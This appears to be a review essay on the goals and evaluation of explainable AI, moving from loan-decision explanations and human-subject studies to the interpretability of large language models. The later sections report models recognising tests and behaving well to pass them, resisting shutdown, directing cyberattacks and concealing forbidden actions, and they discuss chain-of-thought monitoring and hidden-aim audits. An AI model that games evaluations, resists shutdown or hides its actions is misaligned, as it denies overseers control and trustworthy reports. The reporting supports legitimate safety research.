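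They also argue that post-hoc explanation is self-defeating. Let $M_1$ be the black box and $M_2$ a simpler model that explains it. If $M_2$ matches $M_1$ completely, $M_1$ was already interpretable and $M_2$ is superfluous. If it doesn't, people need a third model $M_3$ to explain how the two are related. $M_3$ will either be complete, which makes the whole arrangement unnecessary, or need a fourth model, and so on without end.

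Neither half of the argument works. A complete $M_2$ wouldn't be superfluous if people could understand $M_1$ only with its help, just as being able to translate a text doesn't make the translation superfluous. And an incomplete $M_2$ doesn't always need another model to explain it. The bank can measure how often a five-rule list agrees with its network and tell users where the two differ. Buijsman makes a related reply to Durán and Jongsma, who also argue that explanation tools lead to an infinite regress. A counterfactual, for example, can correctly identify the smallest change that alters a decision, under a stated measure of size, without making the whole model transparent. The argument establishes only Rudin's earlier point that a simplified model can't be a perfect account of a black box, which matters for some goals and not for others.

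Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing XAI with four lines of work. In "interactive AI", experts would test and certify a system's outputs so that ordinary users could rely on the system, as patients rely on paracetamol even though scientists don't fully understand how it works. "AI epistemology" would study when a model's outputs count as scientific knowledge. "User-sensible AI" would adapt communication to particular groups, such as children or patients, usually with a professional as intermediary. "Model-centered interpretability" would keep analysing models for developers, without claiming to explain the world.

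Certification is a serious alternative where people only need to know whether a system works, and it fits Krishnan's advice to pursue the end directly. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks, including biased experts, delays, and unequal access to certified advice. They mention contesting wrong decisions as one purpose of explanations but say little about how an applicant would contest a certified system's decision.

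The other proposals keep much of what they were meant to replace. Developers would still use LIME and similar tools to find faults, under a new name, and Afroogh and colleagues still want explanations tailored to people's age and expertise. Separating these projects would help clarify the purpose of each, but researchers could achieve the same within XAI by stating the topic, audience and goal of their work. Users, developers and regulators would still want different things from AI systems.

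## Testing whether a goal has been reached

Once a bank has decided what its explanations are for, it can check whether they work. Suppose it wants loan officers to notice when the network is wrong. The most direct test would be to show explanations to some officers and not to others, then count how many bad recommendations each group rejects. That is slow and expensive, so researchers usually test something easier and hope the result also holds for the real task.

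### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do. An application-grounded test uses real users and real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Researchers can shorten the task so that more experts agree to take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to check how well explanations from other people help with the same task, as a baseline for the machine's explanations. A good result is strong evidence because the test measures the goal itself.

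A human-grounded test uses simpler tasks, often with members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will do with a new input, or work out what change would make the model give a different output. These tasks measure whether people understand an explanation, even when the model's prediction is wrong.

A functionally-grounded test doesn't require experiments with people. Researchers choose a formal measure, such as the number of rules in a list, and show that their method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this test is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the kind of model being used. It may also suit methods that are too immature to test on people, or cases where testing on people would be unethical.

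| Level | Test for the loan officers' goal | What success shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Officers review applications with or without explanations | These officers catch more mistakes | Whether other lenders, or people with other goals, would benefit |
| Human-grounded | Volunteers use explanations to predict the network's decisions | People understand the network well enough to predict it | Whether they would notice a wrong decision |
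| Functionally-grounded | Software counts the rules and measures how often they match the network | The explanation is short and matches the network | Whether anyone understands it or benefits from it |

The simpler tests are useful only if their results predict those of the more demanding ones, and Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open whether they do. They suggest building a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. A statistical analysis of the table could then show which factors make tasks alike, such as how much time people have to read an explanation. Every cell would need its own experiment, so filling the table would take a lot of work.

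### An explanation as a stand-in for the model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a general way to set up tests that don't involve people. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Methods for explaining neural networks can fail in similar ways, and some produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters.

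The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the model and to judge it by how well it answers a stated range of questions:

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),S_e(q)\big)\right],\qquad e^*\in\underset{e\in\mathcal{E}}{\arg\min}\;L_\mu(e)$$

- $\mathfrak{C}=(f,P_{\mathbf{U}})$ is the system, made up of the network $f$ and the distribution $P_{\mathbf{U}}$ of its inputs, such as the bank's applicants.
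- $q$ is a question about the system, and $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer.
- $\mu$ is a probability distribution over questions, which sets how much each one counts.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of permitted explanations, and $e$ is one of them.
- $S_e(q)$ is the answer that someone would get from $e$.
- $D$ measures how far that answer is from the true one.
- $L_\mu(e)$ is the average error of $e$, and $e^*$ is a permitted explanation with the smallest average error.

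The choice of $\mu$ depends on the goal. To describe a network, we ask about the inputs it normally receives. To predict its behaviour elsewhere, we ask about new kinds of input, and to control it, we ask what would happen if we changed something.

These goals can favour different explanations of the same network. Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone with a low income or low savings and ignores postcodes, but nobody at the bank knows this. The bank permits only explanations that name one factor. The network refused 40 of 100 past applicants, 20 for low income alone, 10 for low savings alone and 10 for both. Of the 40, 35 lived in one postcode area, where the network approved nobody. The other five had a low income but not low savings.

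The bank is about to expand into a new region. Of 100 applicants there, 5 have low income alone, 20 have low savings alone and 15 have both. None of the 100 lives in the old postcode area. To test interventions, the bank goes back to its past applicants, sets everyone's income to low, then to adequate, and averages the two results. The table shows how often each explanation gives the network's actual decision.

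| Supposed reason for refusals | Describing past decisions | Predicting decisions in the new region | Predicting the effect of changing incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | **95%** | 60% | 60% |
| Low income | 90% | 80% | **90%** |
| Low savings | 80% | **95%** | 60% |

The 90% for income in the last column is the average of two cases. When every income is low, the network refuses everyone, so the explanation is always right. When every income is adequate, the network still refuses the 20 people with low savings, so the explanation is right 80% of the time. If $D$ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the average error $L_\mu$ is 0.1.

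The postcode explanation describes past decisions best even though the network never uses postcodes. An auditor who relied on it would wrongly accuse the bank of using them. If the bank also permitted explanations with two factors, "low income or low savings" would be right every time for all three goals. Researchers can sometimes tell from the size of the smallest error that they have permitted too few explanations, but here it is only 5% for past decisions, which might not worry anyone.

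Permitting more explanations can create ties. The paper's example is a tiny network with an input of 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Explanations that keep only A, only B, or both units all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation still leaves a tie between A-only and B-only. Researchers can break the tie by forcing A to 1 while the input is 0. The network's output becomes 1, but the B-only explanation still gives 0, so it is ruled out. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, and only the explanation with both units remains.

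If at least one permitted explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations. A modest goal, such as describing ordinary behaviour, may therefore leave several equally good explanations. Researchers should then report all of them, not just the one their method found.

Researchers should also run the same method on a network that has nothing relevant to find. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to detect whether film reviews were positive or negative from the internal activity of BERT, a language model. At every layer of BERT, the classifiers did much better than guessing. But when the researchers repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters, they found no statistically significant difference between the trained model and the random ones at any layer. Comparing the results only with guessing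 would have made it look as if BERT's training explained the classifiers' success.

The paper acknowledges that the framework doesn't apply to studies of what people understand. A bank could use the framework to choose an accurate stand-in for its network, but would still have to find out how its officers use that stand-in.

### Stating a causal quantity

In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name the exact quantity that would answer their question before they choose a method. They sort questions with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests, but a bank's refusals work just as well. Let $h$ be some internal signal in the network and $y$ its decision:

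- Association: does the signal predict refusals? It does if $p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$.
- Intervention: does changing the signal change how often the network refuses? To find out, researchers set it to a value $\tilde{h}$ and compare $p(y\mid do(h=\tilde{h}))$ with $p(y)$.
- Counterfactual: would the network have approved this particular applicant if the signal had been different?

An association doesn't show what an intervention would do. The signal might predict refusals only because low income affects both, in which case switching it off would change nothing. An intervention's average effect on the refusal rate also doesn't show what would have happened to one applicant.

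Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The wording of roughly half the claims could suggest more than the evidence supported, as when a paper described a correlation by saying that part of a network "encodes" a concept. The researchers judged the strength of claims partly by their verbs and accept that some of those verbs may just be conventional, so the count is better evidence of ambiguous writing than of false findings.

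*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, by Amir-Hossein Karimi, sets out six core questions for XAI, from what explains the distribution of the data to why a decision would have been different. It then offers a proof that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering all six accurately and completely.

The proof shows less than this suggests, because its conclusion follows almost immediately from its premises. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and assumes that any two different models disagree on at least one of the six questions. Karimi also presents the true model as an ideal that researchers can only approximate, which is a more useful way to read the result.

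The main objection is that the demand fits only some goals. An applicant who wants approval next year needs to know about causes in the world, but one checking whether the bank recorded their income correctly doesn't. Karimi accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. This is a large concession because it covers cases like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project.

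Other researchers object that success on well-chosen practical tasks is enough to validate a method, whatever causal quantity it estimates. Joshi and colleagues reply that a method can pass a test and still fail when conditions change, and that stating the quantity and its assumptions helps predict when it will fail. This reply is persuasive for a hospital or bank that will rely on the method for years. It matters less for a scientist looking for ideas to test, and Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success might be enough for exploration.

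Goals that concern people involve a causal quantity too, but a different one from those in the two position papers. It is the effect of showing someone the explanation:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(\text{advice and explanation})]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(\text{advice only})]$$

Here $Y$ could be 1 if a loan officer decides correctly and 0 otherwise. Researchers can estimate this effect without a causal model of the network or the economy by randomly choosing who sees the explanations and comparing the results.

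### Two experiments on catching mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomized experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's formula, and the other half saw the model as a black box. A separate group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

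One of Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded tests is whether people can predict a model's output, and people who saw the two-feature formula did this best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Everyone would have done better on average by accepting those predictions.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they priced it far too high. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though seeing a simple formula improved scores on the human-grounded test. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same results.

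Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd apartment. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants made their own estimates before seeing any model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the mistake better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and seeing the formula was essentially no longer a disadvantage. A bank could adopt both ideas cheaply. But the participants were members of the public, and an experienced loan officer might notice a strange application without a note.

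Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at whether explanations help a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either would alone. Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than the person and AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. In such cases, an explanation can improve joint accuracy just by making people follow the AI more often.

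Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Everyone with the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this could be highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential.

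On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When people also saw a LIME explanation of the recommended answer, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations gave no significant gain on the other two tasks either. Using highlights chosen by a person instead of LIME's also gave no significant gain.

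The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could already see those mistakes. The experiment suggests that a bank should show officers how confident the network is before paying for anything more elaborate. It doesn't count against LIME as a tool for developers, because they use it to inspect a model over hours, not to judge a review in seconds.

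### Results from 2025 and 2026

The same problem is more pressing with newer systems that can write their explanations in ordinary prose. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how people responded to language-model explanations that varied in persuasiveness. The explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions but didn't improve the average accuracy of their decisions. Reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on correct ones, and sometimes more. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable.

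*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a better result. Participants received advice from an AI system that draws on several kinds of data, and the researchers measured appropriate reliance, which is calibrated trust as shown by what people do. Explanations in ordinary language raised it by 2.1 percentage points when the system combined everything into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data. The researchers found no measurable drop in people's willingness to override wrong advice. A bank would want this pattern from calibrated trust, but the gains are small, and there may have been a slight drop that the researchers didn't detect.

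The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of explanations, so their results don't contradict each other. An explanation written to argue for a prediction will probably be convincing even when the prediction is wrong.

Haag (2024) points out in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* that single experiments give inconsistent results. Meta-analyses help by combining many studies. One meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), finds that people do better with AI advice and explanations than with no support, but that explanations add only a little compared with advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

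In the meta-analysis, the type of explanation alone made no significant difference to performance. Buchholz's advice to match the method to the goal could still hold, because the meta-analysis covers only one outcome.

Explanations have a clearer link to trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. This finding doesn't cover calibration, which is whether people trust a system as much as its reliability warrants. Together, the two meta-analyses suggest that a bank that adds explanations should expect its officers to trust the system more, but not necessarily to make much better decisions.

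### How many papers test their claims on people

Most XAI research includes no experiment with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report finding 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases that suggested human testing, such as "user interview". The researchers read these papers and concluded that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an XAI method on people.

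The real share is almost certainly higher, because the search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "trial" and "evaluation", but not "study". It would probably miss the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, whose abstract mentions only "user studies". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five evaluated their methods with users. Its sample was smaller and more selective, so one in five may be too high for the whole field. By either estimate, a large majority of papers offer no evidence from people.

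Many of the existing tests are weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one. A "yes" shows that people like an explanation, but not that they can use it.

Suh and colleagues found several recurring justifications in the papers without human tests. Some researchers considered their method explainable by design. Others thought it was obviously clear because it used short explanations or ordinary language. These justifications rely on qualities of the method, but the apartment experiments show that a quality such as simplicity can fail to achieve the goal it is supposed to serve.

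### Which goals have evidence behind them

The table grades the goals by this evidence and by cases from earlier research.

| Goal | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a model will do | Clear gains from a visible two-feature model in two experiments with 2,000 people | Supported for small transparent models |
| Trusting a system more | Moderate correlation across 90 studies | Supported, but desirable only if the system deserves it |
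| Calibrated trust | Small gains in one 2026 experiment, and more reliance on wrong advice in others | Unsettled |
| Making better decisions | Small average gain over advice alone | Weakly supported |
| Finding flaws in a model | Individual cases, such as the asthma rule | Possible, but nobody knows how many flaws people miss |
| Detecting unfair decisions | No test in 31 of the 34 papers that Langer and colleagues counted | Mostly asserted |
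| Contesting a decision | Not an outcome in any of the experiments above | Mostly asserted |

The popularity of trust as a goal is hard to justify on this evidence, especially since there are other ways to establish trust. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people can decide whether to trust a model by running it and watching what it does. They would first write a "contract" stating the kinds of input, the tasks and what counts as success, then estimate the probability that the model will fulfil it. The bank's contract might require the network to misjudge no more than one in ten applicants in the new region. Shen accepts that looking inside a model can help when people can't state the contract precisely or have little data. Fairness and safety are often hard to state precisely, so this exception covers some of the most important cases.

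The goals in the last two rows of the table lack evidence partly because researchers seldom measure them, although they are not especially hard to test. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested collecting cases of possible discrimination in lending and checking whether a system's output helps lawyers decide them. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, researchers could give people a set of refusals, some based on a wrongly recorded income, and count how many errors they find with and without an explanation.

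## Goals for interpreting large language models

The bank's network only estimates the risk of default, so most questions about it concern its loan decisions. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can then write letters, program computers or assess a loan application, and nobody can list in advance everything people will use it for. Its developers therefore want to understand its general tendencies, such as whether it will deceive users or behave differently during tests.

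Developers are also among the few people who can examine a model's internal workings. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods need direct access to a model's internal numbers, and that the most powerful models are often proprietary. A bank that pays to use one of these models can read its answers but can't examine how the model produced them.

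### What research on model internals does

When an LLM reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the activations represent and how they combine to produce an answer. They often use "interpretability" to mean this research rather than how understandable a model is.

Researchers can rarely interpret a language model by looking at one unit of the network at a time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei recalls that most units in the language models studied at Anthropic, the company he co-founded, responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The researchers made progress with sparse autoencoders, which find combinations of units that correspond to cleaner concepts, called features, such as hedging or hesitating. They found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized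 model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature to see what changes. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

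Simpler tools often do the job. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates, say, whether an answer is false. A steering vector changes the activations. In its simplest form, researchers take two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract the activations $h$ that they produce:

$$v=h(\text{prompt A})-h(\text{prompt B}),\qquad h'=h-\alpha v$$

If prompt A looks like a test and prompt B looks like real use, $v$ roughly represents the difference between them. Subtracting $v$, scaled by $\alpha$, from the activations should make the model behave more as it would in real use, even if no one understands what the rest of the model is doing.

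### What developers want to find out

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from companies, universities and non-profit organisations, treat understanding a model's mechanisms as a means to scientific and engineering goals. Amodei's essay and Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the company's interpretability team published in December 2025, have similar goals but put them in a different order of importance. Sorted by what someone would do with the findings, the main ones are:

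- Scientific understanding: learning how models work, or learning from them about the world. Amodei hopes that researchers can extract biological insight from models that predict DNA and protein sequences.
- Finding faults: working out why a model did something harmful. In a companion post, Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that introduces a security flaw into important code. Its developers would need to know whether it was "scheming" or just "confused", because the two call for very different responses.
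- Checking for harmful aims before release: Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would probably reveal tendencies to deceive people or seek power, among many other problems.
- Monitoring: catching harmful behaviour while people are using the model. Probes suit this because they cost very little to run.
- Changing behaviour: correcting a specific tendency, for instance by suppressing an unwanted concept while the model is learning a new task.
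- Prediction: anticipating what a model will do in situations that its developers haven't tested.

Amodei also mentions a goal closer to explaining a refused loan. The law requires an explanation for some mortgage decisions, so lenders can't use opaque models to make them. He presents this as an obstacle to selling AI, whereas the CJEU was concerned with the applicant's ability to contest the decision.

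The main disagreement is about how much a check before release can establish. In 2025, Anthropic set a target that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Google DeepMind's team thinks interpretability is good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision. It therefore aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means gathering evidence about one suspicious action without trying to prove the whole model is safe. The pneumonia project supports this caution, because finding the asthma problem couldn't show that the networks had no other problems.

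Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. It used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its new priorities are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model's written output doesn't reveal and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does some basic science.

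### Why Google DeepMind changed its measure of success

Google DeepMind's team worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations using a given number of features. This is close to the trade-off between completeness and simplicity that Gilpin and colleagues described. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error would make possible.

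The team had been measuring a quality of its explanations and hoping that this would achieve its goal, but it learned more from practical tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. The autoencoders were better at revealing things that nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that they were useful, but not enough to justify the effort researchers were putting into them.

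The team now begins with a goal for future models and looks for a "proxy task" that it can measure on current ones. For example, to prepare for finding hidden aims, researchers can train a model to have one, then ask colleagues who haven't been told the aim to find it. Anthropic ran such an exercise, and several groups found the aim, some with the help of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind likes this kind of test but warns that in one version the investigators' data included obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could solve part of the problem. Developers of a real model with an accidental aim might have no such documents.

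### A goal, an audience and an action

Orgad and colleagues extend the demand for practical results beyond safety. They call interpretability research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some other objective, such as better performance or well-founded trust. An action is a decision that people would not have made without the insight. Before testing anything, they say, researchers should name a specific problem, the people who could act on the findings and the action that the findings would make possible.

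Orgad and colleagues distinguish two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Suppose researchers find a feature for postcodes in an LLM that a bank uses to assess loans. The claim that this "could make lending fairer" is not concrete, because it doesn't specify what anyone should do. A proposal that the model's developer suppress the feature during credit assessments is much more concrete, but still untested. To validate it, the researchers could suppress the feature and check whether postcodes stop affecting decisions and whether the model still does everything else as well as before.

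They also want researchers to compare the result with simpler methods, which here would mean instructing the model to ignore postcodes. The interpretability method could do worse, because a benchmark called AxBench found that instructions and further training often control LLMs better than interpretability methods do.

The audience affects what counts as a useful finding. A developer might need to know which training examples caused a fault. A doctor needs reasons in medical terms, while an auditor needs a summary of the whole system. Buchholz had already asked authors to state a topic, an audience and a goal. Also stating an action makes the claim easier to check, because others can see whether anyone took the action and whether it worked.

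In its older XAI sense, "actionable" describes an explanation that helps a person get a different result, such as advice to reapply with an income of £45,000. Orgad and colleagues use the word for actions by anyone, and most of their examples are things developers do to models.

Their definition works poorly for favorable results. If an audit finds nothing wrong and the company releases the model on schedule, the audit hasn't changed the company's decision. But it was still worth doing if a bad result would have stopped the release. A better test would be whether any possible finding would have changed the decision.

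### The case for understanding without a use

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replies to Google DeepMind with a story about the telescope. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which were extremely useful. Spyglasses followed in 1608. A year later, Galileo improved the design and showed Venetian senators distant ships hours before they came into view, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical interest, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

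Bau sorts interpretability research into work that aims to detect deception by AI systems, basic science, which studies what thinking, belief and meaning are now that people can take apart a second example of intelligence, and work that aims to expand what people know. Bau considers the last kind the most important and thinks researchers neglect it. For example, Schut and co-authors extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn. This is better evidence that people can learn from explanations than AlphaGo's move 37, which anyone could see without an explanation.

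The Galileo story gives only limited support to research driven by pure curiosity. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text. The story is also a single famous success, which doesn't show how many curious researchers found nothing.

Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a prediction or task that would confirm the insight. Orgad and colleagues also say they don't disagree with Bau, whose argument they interpret as saying that nobody knows which techniques will prove useful. But Bau also says people should pursue these questions "even if there is no practical reason" to answer them. If understanding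 is worth having for its own sake, a measure based on actions will undervalue it however long researchers wait for an application.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) gives practical reasons for trying to understand networks fully. A model that is scheming and one that isn't may behave identically, so developers may have to look inside to tell them apart. Developers who know why a safety method works also have a better chance of predicting when it will fail on a new kind of model.

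Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, argues that researchers can measure progress towards this goal. They can remove everything outside the part of a network that supposedly explains a behaviour and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, components that each contain 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. However, the team used small models that it had trained to be easier to understand, and Gao concedes that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Full understanding is still worth researching, but developers who plan to release a model soon can't rely on it.

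### Two assessments by developers

When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, according to Google DeepMind. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers reduced the model's awareness of being tested with a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

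The work's goal was to check for harmful aims before release, and its clearest finding was that the check had stopped working. The 8% is harder to interpret. The vector might have contained concepts related to bad behaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it an important possibility to rule out. It also regards current alignment tests as contrived, so the 8% can't be taken as the rate at which the model misbehaves with ordinary users.

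In Google DeepMind's own example, its team used other LLMs to search records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. The goal was to find unexpected faults, and the published safety report briefly discussed the results. The search found some awareness of being tested and text that resembled frustration, including "My trust in reality is fading". The search didn't need access to activations, but the team counts it as interpretability because it aims to explain the model's behaviour. Finding such passages doesn't show what caused them or whether training rewarded them.

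Developers have also begun to investigate incidents after release. According to Lindsey, Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's team has helped establish the causes and explain them publicly. This makes the public one of the audiences for explanations, though it relies on the developer's account of its own product.

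### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many LLMs write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like the ideal explanation because it is in ordinary language and needs no special tools. It can also suggest what to investigate. For example, Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown while solving a series of maths problems, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. The written reasoning suggested that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down.

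The team tested this idea by stating in the instructions that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then complied every time. This is good evidence that the model had been confused, though a clearer order might also work on a model that had resisted for another reason. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so the result doesn't extend to every model.

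Researchers can also measure how much a written step affects the answer. They let the model continue many times from just before a sentence $s_i$, then many times from just after it, and compare how often it gets the right answer:

$$\Delta_i=P(\text{correct}\mid s_1,\ldots,s_i)-P(\text{correct}\mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})$$

If 40 of 100 continuations are correct without the sentence and 85 of 100 with it, $\Delta_i$ is 0.45, so the sentence matters a great deal. But the measure covers only what the model wrote. Suppose an LLM approves a loan application and repeatedly refuses an otherwise identical one from another postcode, while its reasoning mentions only the applicant's debts. No analysis of the sentences about debt would reveal that the postcode made the difference.

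*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, warns that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what happens inside it. Google DeepMind was more positive in late 2025, calling written reasoning surprisingly faithful, especially on the most complex tasks, but also fragile. Both views can be true if models rely on written steps mainly for problems they cannot solve without them.

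If so, written reasoning should become less informative as models improve, and recent comparisons suggest that it does. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither comparison shows how often the written reasoning includes the true cause of an answer. A bank would want that figure before sending an LLM's reasoning to an applicant, because without it the bank couldn't assume that the text describes the principles "actually applied", as the CJEU requires.

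### The nine goals of 2019, seven years on

The table matches the nine goals that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues listed with the nearest goals for LLMs.

| Goal in 2019 | Nearest goal for LLMs |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Understanding how a model produces its answers |
| Transferability | Predicting behaviour in new situations |
| Trustworthiness | Checking for harmful aims before release |
| Confidence | Using activations to estimate when an answer is wrong |
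| Interactivity | Changing behaviour, usually by developers instead of users |
| Causality | Learning about the world from a model, as in biology |
| Fairness | No separate goal for Amodei or Google DeepMind |
| Privacy awareness | No separate goal for Amodei or Google DeepMind |
| Accessibility | None |

Fairness and privacy have dropped out mainly from the developers' statements. Orgad and colleagues still include them, for example to check whether a medical model relies too heavily on patients' demographic details, or to remove private information from a model. Accessibility, which was meant for people without technical training, has dropped out more completely, because research on models' internals requires more expertise.

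The 2019 list named people affected by decisions, such as refused applicants, as an audience for several goals, whereas developers of large language models mostly discuss what they themselves need to know.

Several newer goals have no real counterpart in the 2019 list, including making sure that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, distinguishing a harmful aim from a mistake, and keeping a model's written reasoning useful for monitoring. When the 2019 list was written, people could assume that a model would treat a test case like any other. That is still true of the bank's network, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated test cases differently.

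## Building a shared criterion for classifying work by goal

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues proposed their nine goals as a criterion for classifying XAI papers, but they didn't publish rules for deciding which goals a paper pursues. Two people sorting the same papers with that list would probably disagree about many of them, and neither could show that the other was wrong. A shared criterion would be a set of rules that leads different readers to assign the same work to the same goal. Researchers have already worked out much of what such rules need, mostly while classifying other things, such as XAI methods and app reviews.

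### Why taxonomies of methods disagree

Experts disagree about how to classify methods as well as goals, even though methods ought to be easier to classify because anyone can check how they work, whereas a goal depends on what researchers intended. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that present or discuss such taxonomies. Depending on the taxonomy, LIME is a surrogate model, an "explanation by simplification" or a feature-importance method.

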